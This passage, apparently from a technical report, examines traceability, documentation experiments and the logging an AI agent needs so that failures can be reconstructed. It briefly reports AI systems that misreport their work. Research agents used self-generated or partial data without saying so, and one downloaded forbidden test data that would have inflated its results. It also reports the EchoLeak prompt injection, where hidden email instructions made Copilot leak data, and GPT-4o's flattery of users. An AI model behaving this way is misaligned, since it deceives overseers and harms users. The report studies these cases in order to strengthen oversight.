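FMEA mostly considers one failure at a time, so it can miss accidents caused by interactions among people and components. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) to investigate such accidents. CAST treats safety as a problem of control. Workers control a process, managers control working conditions, and regulators oversee the company. Each level needs accurate feedback from the one below.

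An analyst first identifies the hazard and the safety constraint that the system violated, then draws the control structure that should have enforced the constraint. For each level of that structure, the analyst asks what the people there were responsible for, what they did, what they believed was happening and why their actions made sense to them at the time. The analyst also looks for problems that affected several levels, such as poor communication or gradual changes in working practice, and then recommends improvements.

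In the Alaska Airlines door plug accident, CAST would look beyond the worker who closed the plug without its bolts. It would ask why the door team had so little experience with plugs, why inspectors depended on a removal record that nobody had created, why managers had not finished their risk assessment of removals, and why the regulator's inspectors had not mentioned the removal instruction in any of the breaches they had recently recorded. Each question could lead to a different correction, whereas a search for a single root cause might stop at the worker and recommend training or punishment. The American accident investigators also looked well beyond the worker, so CAST isn't necessary to avoid blaming one person, but it makes it harder to end an investigation too soon.

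CAST also has drawbacks. It does not rank the contributing factors, and managers and regulators could have done more before almost any accident, so an organisation with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first. Analysts also need to know what people believed and decided, which they can rarely learn from automatic recordings alone.

### The link that learning breaks

To repair a fault in conventional software, engineers find the code that implements the requirement and change it. A neural network has no such code, because its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which are numbers that a training algorithm adjusts using examples. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match these weights to specific functions. They conclude that developers cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives for a learned model.

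Aravantinos and Diehl argue that the difficulty begins before training. Engineers use neural networks for tasks that they cannot break into steps, such as recognising pedestrians in photographs. If they could write adequate low-level requirements, they could program the task by hand. The training data, the network's architecture and the training settings take the place of those requirements. Software could in principle calculate which training examples most influenced a given weight, but a reviewer still wouldn't know what the weight was for.

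*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem partly to neural networks violating DO-178C's assumption of determinism, which is that the same input always produces the same output. This explanation seems wrong for many networks intended for aircraft. Once its weights are fixed after training, a network can give the same output every time it receives the same input, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe such outputs as "neither random nor unpredictable". The paper's other argument is stronger. The requirements document specifies neither the training process nor the weights, so engineers may be able to reproduce a failure exactly and still not know which part of the network to repair.

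Using a learned component weakens a second check in DO-178C. Developers measure which parts of the code their tests have never run, because those parts may contain functions that nobody intended. But a neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a study in which one randomly chosen input ran 100 percent of the code. A developer can therefore run all of the code in tests without finding out much about how the network behaves.

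Bloomfield and colleagues examined what this means for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They held workshops in which experts looked for reasons to doubt such arguments, and one doubt they recorded was poor traceability. Developers can link a requirement to training data, learning settings and test cases, but typically not to the elements of the model that satisfy it. They can show that the model handles particular examples correctly, but not that it will handle every case the requirement covers. Sometimes the closest link is to the entire network, which does little to help locate a fault.

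Learned components are also harder to correct. A programmer who repairs `choose_sensor` can usually leave the other functions alone. Retraining a network to recognise more pedestrians may change any of its weights and could make it worse at recognising cyclists. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend compensating for the missing links with more testing, including tests of the effects of each change.

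The problem is confined to the learned part of the system. The Mayo Clinic's troponin fault was in the mapping from laboratory codes to a model feature, which staff could read and repair without knowing anything about the model's parameters. So it makes sense to check the surrounding software and data connections before looking for the cause of a failure in what the model has learned.

### Where the links break in practice

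For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people from five companies about the software that cars use to perceive their surroundings. They held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022. Seven participants, in four of the interviews, raised traceability. One said that when a car misses a performance target, it is hard to find the module responsible, because each module may work properly on its own but behave strangely when combined with another.

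Participants more often discussed the difficulty of breaking down requirements, which came up in every interview. One said they could roughly estimate how accurate a driving function needed to be, but not how precisely people should label the training images. To find that out, developers had to translate the requirement into one about data, and details could get lost. So even the link from requirement to data, which Bloomfield and colleagues consider possible, can be vague in practice.

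The researchers found some participants through their own contacts, and people in a group may not repeat a point a colleague has already made. Seven out of 19 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many engineers have trouble with traceability. The study is more useful for showing where the trouble occurs.

### Linking requirements to data and scenarios

If engineers can't link a requirement to weights, they can still link it more precisely to data and tests. Aravantinos and Diehl propose a "domain coverage model", which divides the conditions in a requirement into smaller parts. A requirement to recognise obstacles in towns applies equally to every urban image in a dataset, so linking them all to it explains little. Engineers could instead divide "urban" into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on, and link each image to the relevant part. A part with too many images may be too broad,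 while one with too few may be too narrow or reveal a gap in the dataset.

These links can help with diagnosis as well as planning. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 196 of 10,000 pedestrians, or about 2 percent. If the developers have linked each test image to a scenario, they may find that the detector missed 96 of 9,600 pedestrians in daylight but 100 of 400, or 25 percent, on rainy nights. They still would not know which weights were responsible, but they could check two plausible causes, too few rainy nights in the training data and incorrect labels. One participant in the car study suspected that people labelled pedestrians less accurately on rainy nights, and another described selecting more samples from conditions, such as snow, in which a model performed badly.

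Deciding when the scenarios are complete is difficult. A participant asked whether coverage for child pedestrians should be defined by their size in the image, the conditions around them, or how much the children themselves vary. The most dangerous situations may also be too rare to show up in a summary of the data, and engineers cannot safely stage all of them on real roads.

Good coverage still doesn't prove that the network learned what its developers intended. A reviewer raised this objection to Aravantinos and Diehl's paper, which the safety conference SAFECOMP rejected in 2019, writing that the proposed link gives no confidence that a trained network will fulfil its requirement. The criticism is fair if the method is meant as a guarantee, but the method could still help find gaps in the data, much as the empty cell did for the pressure unit.

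Aravantinos and Diehl also suggest recording the engineers' decisions, which people can understand even when they cannot understand the network's weights. Each new version of a network would link to the previous one, with test results showing that it was better. They admit that a developer could cheat by leaving out intermediate versions. An overall improvement could also hide worse performance in one scenario, unless the developers compare the scenarios separately.

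Bloomfield and colleagues propose narrowing the requirement so that it states which cases the system can and cannot detect, and linking more tests to it. Developers can also add a monitor that restricts what the learned component may do. If the monitor is conventional software, they can trace its requirements to code in the usual way, but it will catch only the problems it was designed to detect.

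Aviation authorities are asking for better records of data while limiting where airlines can use learned components. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, European guidance calls for requirements on the completeness, accuracy and labelling of data, and for documentation of the process from raw data to deployed model. The European regulator said it would not initially accept machine learning in items at the two most critical of the five design assurance levels, A and B. A draft international standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), has the same limit and covers only models that stop learning before deployment.

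At level D, the second least critical, developers can avoid the broken link. Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, because DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at level D. For an early trial, the American company Collins Aerospace chose a level D function, a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, and agreed with the US regulator on how to demonstrate compliance. Pilots can ignore a bad suggestion, so the system can be acceptable even though nobody can trace that suggestion to particular weights.

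## Do documentation and traceability measurably help people find faults?

Few researchers have measured how much more often people find a fault when they have good records, which requires giving the same problem to people with and without them. Most of these experiments are small. An accident report cannot provide that comparison, though a case such as Air France 447 makes it easy to see why accident investigators and safety engineers mostly take the value of records for granted.

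### Links between requirements and code

*Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015) reports one of the larger experiments, which used ordinary software. In it, 71 people redid real maintenance tasks on two existing programs, the planning tool GanttProject and the healthcare system iTrust. They did half of the tasks with traceability links and half without, and sketched their solutions on paper to reduce the effect of programming skill. With the links, they worked 24 percent faster on average and produced 50 percent more correct solutions.

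These effects are large, but they concern a late stage of the work. Every participant received a task, so somebody had already noticed that the program needed changing, and the links helped people work out what to change. A developer whose program is failing silently has no task to start from. The experiment also didn't measure the hours it takes to create the links and keep them up to date. Mäder and Egyed's *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability?* describes an earlier experiment with 52 subjects that included bug fixes, but those subjects also received their tasks.

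The size of the benefit probably varies a great deal. In *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022) studied links from a requirement back to its origins, such as a customer's request, and concluded that the benefits depend strongly on the people, their tasks and the project.

Another approach is to compare defect rates between projects with more and less complete links. But a team disciplined enough to maintain its links probably also reviews its code more carefully and writes more tests, so the links may explain only part of any difference in defects. Researchers can adjust for a project's size and age, but adjusting for how well people run it is much harder. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets the links.

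### A datasheet for a flawed dataset

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) describes what is probably the most direct experiment on written documentation in AI. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a task with built-in ethical problems. In the task, a jewellery chain wanted software to detect faces on its shop cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 training photographs, which Boyd had selected so that about 71 percent appeared to show men and 89 percent white people. A model trained on them could well perform worse on women and people who aren't white.

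Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet describing how the photographs had been collected. All 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they explored the material and made a plan. Boyd then interviewed them and asked directly about ethical or legal issues only in her last question.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
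|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The gap between seven of eleven and four of twelve could easily be due to chance. If the eleven engineers who spoke up would have done so with or without a datasheet, random assignment would have put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15 percent of the time.

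By the end of the interview, every engineer without a datasheet had named at least one issue (bottom rows of the table), so they knew enough to recognise one. Boyd suggests that they may have noticed issues while working but thought them irrelevant to the task. In that case, a colleague who asked about ethical problems might achieve much of what the datasheet did, with less work. But asking wouldn't tell the engineers facts such as which website the photographs came from.

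The datasheet also disclosed some of the problems the engineers were meant to notice. It stated that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their publication. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether engineers read and use a warning, and is weaker evidence on whether a datasheet helps them find a flaw its writer missed. Boyd also held the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when more engineers than usual may have been thinking about race and policing.

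Still, the engineers did more than repeat the warnings. The datasheet prompted six moments of recognition, and three came while an engineer was reading a technical passage. One engineer read that the photographs were a random sample, wondered how representative they were, and recalled that image processing often has trouble with skin tones. Facts about a dataset can apparently make a reader suspicious even when the writer does not label them as a problem.

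### From noticing to acting

Boyd's engineers made plans but didn't build anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about correcting faults. The four engineers who considered looking for a different dataset all had the datasheet, but one engineer without it considered the more drastic step of stopping the project.

Some engineers who noticed the imbalance proposed questionable fixes. One looked for ways to darken the skin in existing photographs and planned to automate the process. Another had the same idea but dropped it because facial features also differ. The engineers also disagreed about what a balanced dataset would look like. Some wanted it to match the shop's customers or the US population, while others wanted equal numbers from each group. Many worried about privacy, but Boyd found only two who considered doing anything about it.

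Later experiments come a little closer to measuring people's decisions. *RiskRAG* (2025) presents a system that writes risk reports for AI models. Its creators designed and evaluated it in studies with a total of 181 developers, designers and media professionals. The reports made people more cautious in choosing a model than the risk sections of ordinary model cards did. This is an improvement only if people become more cautious about the models that have faults, since a reader can become warier of every model without finding a fault in any of them.

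The format of a document can matter as well as its content. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), people who used a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits completed tasks such as writing an email faster, and did better work, than people who used a longer report. Some participants complained that the card lacked depth, which would probably matter more to someone diagnosing a failure than to someone summarising the risks for a colleague.

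### Checking AI-run research against its logs

The most recent experiments are on AI systems that do scientific research. These systems can produce a polished paper along with thousands of lines of code and logs, so researchers can compare what a reviewer finds with and without the logs.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that run experiments and write papers without human help. Both systems sometimes generated their own data, or used only part of the data they had received, without mentioning it in the paper. The researchers then had a language model look for such methodological flaws. It classified 51 percent of cases correctly from the paper alone and 74 percent when it also had the logs and code. If about half of the cases were flawed, 51 percent is no better than guessing. The experiment did not test human reviewers.

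In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how well people found errors, but with only eight reviewers. Their research system saves a checkpoint at each step, a stored state that someone can inspect or restore. The researchers planted errors in a paper about one of the system's runs and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an AI auditor that could search them.

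Reviewers with the checkpoints and auditor found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, while those without them found 0.25. Of the 33 problems reported by the first group, 14 matched a planted error, compared with one of the 21 reported by the second. The remaining reports may also have been right, since the paper may have contained unplanted mistakes.

The difference is large even for such a small experiment, but it's unclear how much of it is due to the records, because nobody received the checkpoints without the auditor. The planted errors misrepresented what was in the code or logs, and comparing the paper with the records is especially good at finding such errors. If a system had chosen a bad method and reported it accurately, the paper and the records would have agreed. Queen and colleagues were also testing their own system.

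They also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the records, though it tested an AI auditor rather than people. They took 50 claims from a finished project, inflated 25 of them, and asked the auditor to identify the false ones. They measured success by F1 score, which is high only if the auditor flags most of the false claims and few of the true ones. The auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 with the project's records and 0.268 with only the report.

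How the records were organised also mattered. The same auditor did worse with records from two other research systems, even though those records often contained the necessary evidence. One report omitted a warning that the researching agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Another report overstated coverage as 58.7 percent when the true figure was 44.3 percent. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary pointed to a separate file for the true figure instead of stating it. A human investigator with a deadline would presumably have similar trouble.

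### What published documents leave out

Boyd's datasheet gave detailed answers and stated the dataset's main weakness, but real documents are often much worse. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) counts the documentation cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, on 4 July 2022. Only 21,902 of 55,280 models (40 percent) and 1,925 of 6,758 datasets (28 percent) had a card that wasn't blank. The researchers read 378 of the model cards and found little about performance metrics, recommendations or the caveats that somebody looking for a fault would most want to read.

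These figures allow a rough estimate of how much today's documents could help. In Boyd's experiment, a datasheet raised the share of engineers who spoke up unprompted by about 30 percentage points. If only 28 percent of datasets have any documentation, the average gain across all datasets would be

0.28 × 30 ≈ 8 percentage points,

and that assumes every card is as candid as Boyd's datasheet. The estimate is crude, because the 30 points are uncertain and popular datasets may well have better documentation than obscure ones. The count is also four years old. But it shows why a document that works in an experiment may do little in practice.

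A larger survey, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), analysed 32,111 model cards from the same website. Most had a section on training. The researchers point out that nobody checks model cards for balance or completeness as reviewers check scientific papers. They also added detailed cards to models as an experiment, and downloads rose moderately. This tested documentation under real conditions, but it didn't measure whether the cards helped people find faults. More downloads mean that the cards made the models more attractive, whereas a card that exposed a serious fault ought to make a model less attractive.

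People who write model cards usually want others to use the model, which suggests a conflict of interest. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß (2025) found that developers wrote mainly about capabilities and reliability and tended to overlook fairness, explainability and user autonomy. The analysis covered only ten model cards, along with guidelines and earlier studies. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews and other qualitative work in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented.

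Lack of time and guidance may explain poor documentation as much as self-interest does. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* draws on interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company. They both create and use datasets, so they would benefit from good documentation. Yet their documentation practices were "largely ad-hoc and myopic", a phrase quoted in *Right the docs* (2023), which adds that documentation alone cannot remove bias from a dataset.

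### Is documentation just paperwork?

Evidence from medical devices partly supports the view, held by some engineers, that documentation is something they produce for an auditor and then forget. In the United States, manufacturers send the Food and Drug Administration traceability records for the software in their devices. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes an analysis of such submissions. All of the manufacturers had tried to follow the agency's guidance, yet almost every submission had serious deficiencies. Some links were missing, some were redundant, and some were at the wrong level of detail, which made their purpose hard to understand.

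Rempel blames the way people create the links. Developers often add them as an afterthought and make mistakes that nobody detects. Even correct links become outdated as the software changes. Regulation can also slow corrections, because the cost of having a product assessed and certified discourages companies from changing it afterwards. Rempel calls this the "Big Freeze" problem.

Documents can also reassure people too easily. One of Boyd's engineers said that having a datasheet might mean somebody had already discussed the concerns about the data. The reassurance did no harm in this case, because the engineer still read the datasheet critically and spent longer than anyone else thinking through the ethical issues, but a busier reader might have stopped there. Boyd also warns that engineers who are asked the same ethical question at every meeting may develop "a habitual 'no'", and suggests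 asking at irregular intervals instead. The Boeing inspector who checked only the signatures before signing off the area around the door plug had developed something like this habit.

All this is good evidence that many documents are poor, but weaker evidence that people would find more faults without them. An outdated link might waste a developer's time by pointing to the wrong part of a program, but it might also save time by leading to a function near the right one. A company that stopped writing documents would also lose the good ones.

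Software can write many of the records itself, which is a better reply to the objection. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a research system for robot navigation that saves every consultation and revision because later steps depend on them. These records don't rely on an engineer remembering to fill in a form, and they stay up to date as long as the system runs.

In a protein modelling project described by Queen and colleagues, their system downloaded test data it was not supposed to see, which would have inflated its results. An audit agent found the round in which this happened, so the researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of round five, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. With only a final report, they might have missed the problem, or noticed it and had to discard the whole project.

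However, automatic records also have gaps. The navigation system did not store its users' conversations with collaborators, although these could have influenced the research. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that such records show what a system ran but not why a claim is correct. Automatic records can therefore replace much of the clerical work, but a person still has to write down what the system is meant to do and its known limits.

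Developers of traceability tools rarely test whether the tools help people find faults. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), for example, introduces software that links an agent's prompts, decisions and outputs so that a user can trace a wrong result back to its source. Its evaluation is a demonstration on a 3D printing workflow, which shows that a user can search these links but not that the links help people find more faults or find them sooner.

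### Experiments that nobody seems to have run

Nobody appears to have tested whether model cards, system cards or datasheets help people find faults in AI systems already in use. No study seems to have followed documented and undocumented AI systems over time and compared how many failures people noticed and corrected. Whether an outdated model card is better or worse than none is equally untested.

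Some of these experiments would not be very difficult. If the real difference is as large as the one Boyd observed, repeating her study with about 40 engineers in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. To separate the effect of records from that of an AI auditor, researchers would need four groups of reviewers: one given the records, one given the auditor, one given both and one given neither.

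Testing whether people notice silent failures would take longer, because the participants must not know there is a fault to find. A hospital could run a copy of a prediction model alongside the real one, without using the copy's scores for patients, and introduce a fault into the copy, such as an unrecognised laboratory code. It could then give some maintenance teams daily summaries of the copy's inputs and others only its final scores, and measure how many days each team took to notice the fault and how many more to repair it successfully.

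## What must be recorded so that an AI failure can be reconstructed?

Investigators of a failure can only use what someone chose in advance to record. The developers of an AI agent choose which fields its software will write at each step, usually without knowing what will go wrong. A small invented failure can show what each field is for.

### A refund that broke the rules

An online shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase, down from 60. A customer who paid $480 for an espresso machine 45 days ago asks the shop's support agent for her money back. That agent passes the case to a second agent, which looks up the order, searches the shop's policies, decides that the customer qualifies and calls the payment tool. Refunds above $250 need a supervisor's approval, which arrives after four seconds. Every step reports success, and an accountant notices the mistake five weeks later.

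The model may have miscounted the days, the customer may have slipped in an instruction, or the supervisor may have been careless. A good record of the run would let the shop choose among these explanations.

| Field | Entry for the refund | What nobody could find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | `req-5521` | Which customer message led to the payment |
| Trace identifier | `trace-88c0` | Which of the day's log entries belong to this run |
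| Parent step | Policy search, started by the refund agent | Which agent asked for the search |
| Time | Search at 14:02:12, payment at 14:02:20 | Whether the agent checked the policy before paying |
| Model version | The exact model that answered | Whether the trouble began when the model changed |
| Prompt version | `refund-prompt-17` | What instructions the agent had that day |
| Retrieved document | `returns-policy`, version 3 | Which rule the agent had in front of it |
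| Tool call and result | Refund $480 on order 7314: paid | Whether the agent or the payment tool chose the amount |
| Permissions | Up to $500, with approval above $250 | Whether the agent could have paid on its own |
| Acting agent | Refund agent 2.3, for customer C-204 | Which agent paid, and on whose behalf |
| Human approval | Supervisor S-9, shown the words "within policy" | Whether a person had the facts to object |

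The cause here is the retrieved document. The agent applied the 60-day limit from version 3 of the policy, which nobody had removed from the search index when version 4 came out. Without a record of the retrieved document, the shop would see a correct purchase date, a sensible prompt and a wrong refund, and would probably blame the model. It might then rewrite the prompt or switch models, and the next customer with a 45-day-old purchase could still get a refund by mistake.

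The approval entry must also record what the supervisor saw. The screen showed the agent's summary but not the purchase date, so approving the refund was understandable. A reader who found only "approved" in the record might conclude that the supervisor had checked the refund and got it wrong.

The identifiers alone can't be used to explain a failure, but the other fields are hard to use without them. If the shop handles 60 requests a minute, about ten begin in any ten seconds, and their log entries are too mixed together to separate by time alone. The parent step is also needed, because when two agents work in parallel, consecutive entries may be unrelated.

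### Activity logs, system documentation and tools

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start with the possible causes of an incident and identify the records that could be used to test them. They divide causes into system factors, such as training data and system prompts (the developer's standing instructions); contextual factors, such as the task and the information the agent finds; and cognitive errors, which are observable mistakes such as overlooking an input. They use the last term without assuming that agents think as people do. The old policy is a contextual factor, while a miscounted date would have been a cognitive error.

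They sort the useful records into three categories. The first, activity logs, holds the inputs and outputs of the model and of the scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its user and tools. The second, system documentation and access, covers model versions, change logs, settings and, for serious incidents, access to the model itself. The third, tool information, covers what each tool can do, which version the agent used, who gave the agent access, and any errors.

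Most of the refund record belongs to the first category, so the other two show what it lacks. With a change log, the shop could see when prompt 17 replaced prompt 16 and check whether wrong refunds began that day. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it. If order 7314 had already received a refund, a second payment call would look the same as the first, and only the earlier state of the order would reveal the duplicate. Their table of useful information has no row for human approvals, however. The scaffolding's logs might include them, but a shop that used the table as a checklist could easily leave out what the supervisor saw.

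The table lists reasoning traces, in which a model writes out its reasoning, as useful for testing all three kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace does not always match the process that produced the answer. A trace can suggest that the agent relied on the old policy, but the retrieved document is better evidence that the agent had received that policy.

EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little outsiders can establish without such records. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request or had distinguished them and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email,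 the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the change logs for Microsoft's defences. The two explanations could call for different repairs, so without those records outsiders also can't judge whether the patch was adequate.

### A common format for traces

The shop's support agent, refund agent and payment tool may come from three suppliers. If each supplier names its fields differently, someone has to translate the records before joining them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for the data that software emits about its own operation. Its traces consist of spans, each of which records one operation with its start and end times, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent span. Its conventions for generative AI add standard names for things such as the agent, model and tool.

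An April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers much of the refund record. It has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, since a request for "gpt-4" might go to "gpt-4-0613". Some fields can be wrong, such as the provider field, which holds the recording software's best guess because one company's interface can pass requests on to another company's model.

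The requirement is even weaker for the record of retrieved documents, which was used to solve the refund case. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes this record optional. Software that keeps it should include at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document. An entry with `returns-policy` and a score of 0.95 would meet that minimum without showing that the agent had received version 3. The shop would have to add the version to the identifier. The standard list of operations includes running a tool and retrieving documents but not asking a person for approval, so suppliers record approvals in their own ways.

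The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from v1.37 to v1.41, and retrieval got its own span only in v1.40. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* reports that the project moved the conventions into a separate repository in June 2026. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, found no official release there as of 21 August. The conventions still had "development" status on 8 October, when Fngi (2026) warned in *Day 29｜展望* that if a field is renamed, a dashboard that filters on the old name can lose part of its data without showing an error.

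Adopting the conventions also takes substantial engineering time for each new AI framework, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project is testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

### What the default settings leave out

Even a shop with tracing software may not have a record of what its messages contained. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes traces that are on by default for new sessions and show the recorded inputs and outputs of each step. By contrast, Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, describes tracing that a developer has to switch on, with a separate setting for recording content. With content off, the trace would show that the refund agent had called the policy search and how long the search took, but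 not what it returned.

Similar differences exist within a single platform. Cloudflare, which runs other companies' software on its network, introduced agent tracing in August 2026. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Agent Tracing, with Truncation Limits and Uneven Payload Defaults* (2026) reports that the platform's Flue agent framework stores messages and tool results unless the developer opts out, while its Think framework stores them only if the developer opts in. Many teams probably choose a framework for other reasons and end up with its default recording policy.

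Cloudflare warns that its traces are not a complete record of a conversation. It may truncate long messages and tool results. If someone had hidden an instruction at the end of a long document, truncation could remove the part an investigator needed. Cloudflare's approval spans also do not measure how long a person took to respond, so they could not show that the supervisor had spent only four seconds on the refund. Anthropic's SDK does record that wait, as a separate span.

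Other gaps appear only when recording fails. If Anthropic's software cannot reach the server that collects the traces, by default the agent keeps working and the software discards the data without alerting the application. The software normally sends traces every five seconds, and any unsent traces are lost if somebody kills the process. An agent that crashes its own machine would therefore tend to lose the traces from its last few seconds, which are usually the most informative.

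By default, the identity fields record the credential that the software used to call Anthropic. In a service with thousands of customers, every action would appear to come from the service unless the developer added each customer's identity to the request.

These tools are becoming easier to connect. In October 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces from its main platform to the monitoring tools developers already use (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). But connections between companies can still be missing. According to its *Known limitations*, Cloudflare does not propagate trace identifiers when it exports traces to external platforms, so an investigator may have to match records from the two sides by time or order number.

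### Identifying data, code and models

The model and prompt versions in the refund record are only names, and people can reuse a name for something that has changed. A hash is harder to reuse by mistake because it is a short number computed from a file of any length, and changing a single character almost certainly gives a completely different number. For SHA-256, a widely used hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

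If the shop had trained the refund model itself, its lineage record could list the hashes of the training data, the training code, the settings and the finished model. If someone later discovered that 300 training examples taught the 60-day limit, the shop could look up every model trained on that version of the data. The shop would also have to keep the files, because a hash can identify the data but can't restore it.

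Chen and colleagues' system, FG-Trac, logs how training uses each example and replaces each person's identifier with its SHA-256 hash. These logs supplement the lineage record, because a dataset's hash shows that an example was available but not that the training program used it.

Chen and colleagues measured the time and storage the records required on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images. Each pass through the training data took 9.47 seconds with the records and 9.31 without. After 100 passes, the records filled about 1.2 gigabytes, more than six times the size of the uncompressed images. On two sets of brain scans, recording made each pass take 2.48 and 2.93 times as long, though the slower of the two took only about 1.3 seconds. Storage grows with the number of recorded events, so these results don't show whether the method would be practical for a large language model,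 which trains on vastly more data.

Hashing alone is also weak protection for an identifier. If patients have six-digit numbers, anyone can hash all one million of them and look for a match. Adding a secret value to each number before hashing would prevent this.

A company that uses a model through a provider's API can't hash the model's weights, because it never receives them. It has to rely on the name the provider returns to identify the model.

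### Why a run cannot simply be repeated

Cloudflare's dashboard has a feature called session replay, which displays the stored messages without running the agent again. If an investigator does run the refund agent again, it might not make the same mistake, for at least three reasons.

One reason is sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then draws one at random. Suppose the software has a 99 percent chance of drawing the same token as before at each of 200 steps. The chance of getting the same answer in full is

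0.99^200 ≈ 0.13.

An agent that words its output differently often reaches the same decision, but a single different token can also lead it to call a different tool. Setting a seed, which fixes the starting point of the random draws, reduces this variation. According to OpenTelemetry's description of the seed field, requests with the same seed are only "more likely" to return the same result. Small rounding differences between servers can still change which token the model produces.

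The provider may also have changed the system since the failure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot, and the new version flattered users too much. OpenAI suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had caused the problem in combination. In May 2025 xAI changed its chatbot's system prompt, and the chatbot began to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues use both cases as examples of system factors. A customer with complete records of its own prompts might still have been unable to reproduce an earlier answer, because the provider had made the change. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to keep change logs and, when an incident is serious enough, to give investigators secure access to the same model version and runtime environment.

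Calling the tools again can also cause problems. By the time the accountant notices the refund, somebody may have cleaned up the policy index, and running the payment tool again would send the customer another $480. The investigator can avoid both problems by giving the model the stored results instead. This works as long as the model makes the same calls as before, but if it makes a new call, such as one for the customer's earlier returns, the record contains no result for it. Ezell and colleagues suggest linking incident reports to archived copies of public web pages from the time of the incident, which would fill part of this gap.

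A full transcript can therefore establish what the agent received and did, even if nobody can reproduce the agent's behavior. To show that the old policy caused the refund, the shop would need to repeat the decision many times with each version of the policy and compare the results.

### Showing that nobody has edited the log

A record is less useful if someone with a motive could have changed it. Suppose an employee who had switched off the approval requirement later adds a false approval to the log. A hash chain can expose such an edit. The logging software calculates a value for each new entry from that entry and the value before it:

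h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i),

where H is a hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. If the employee alters entry 7, the correct value of h(7) changes, and so does every value after it. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that it no longer matches the stored values.

But an employee who can edit the entries can probably edit the stored values too. He could recalculate every value from h(7) onward, and the log would be consistent again. The edit is detectable only if someone he doesn't control has a copy of the chain's latest value from before the edit. If that copy is h(20), he would have to find different entries that also produce h(20), which is practically impossible with a good hash function. If the shop sends the latest value to its auditor every hour, an employee can still rewrite entries up to an hour old without causing a mismatch.

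FG-Trac uses a hash tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains, and puts that last hash on a blockchain that the developer does not control. Unlike a hash chain, a tree lets a person check one entry without recalculating all the others, using about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their trees, the results matched the published hashes in every run. This shows that the bookkeeping works, but it does not show that the system would survive an attack. They say the system does not address operators who deliberately bypass or suppress logging before the hashes are published.

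Neither method can prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the refund agent had recorded an approval that no supervisor gave, the chain would preserve the false entry. The Boeing mechanic who stamped the rivets as replaced would have caused the same problem in a tamper-evident system. A second source helps more. If the approval system kept its own log, an investigator could check whether the supervisor had clicked the button.

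### Cost, privacy and legal risk

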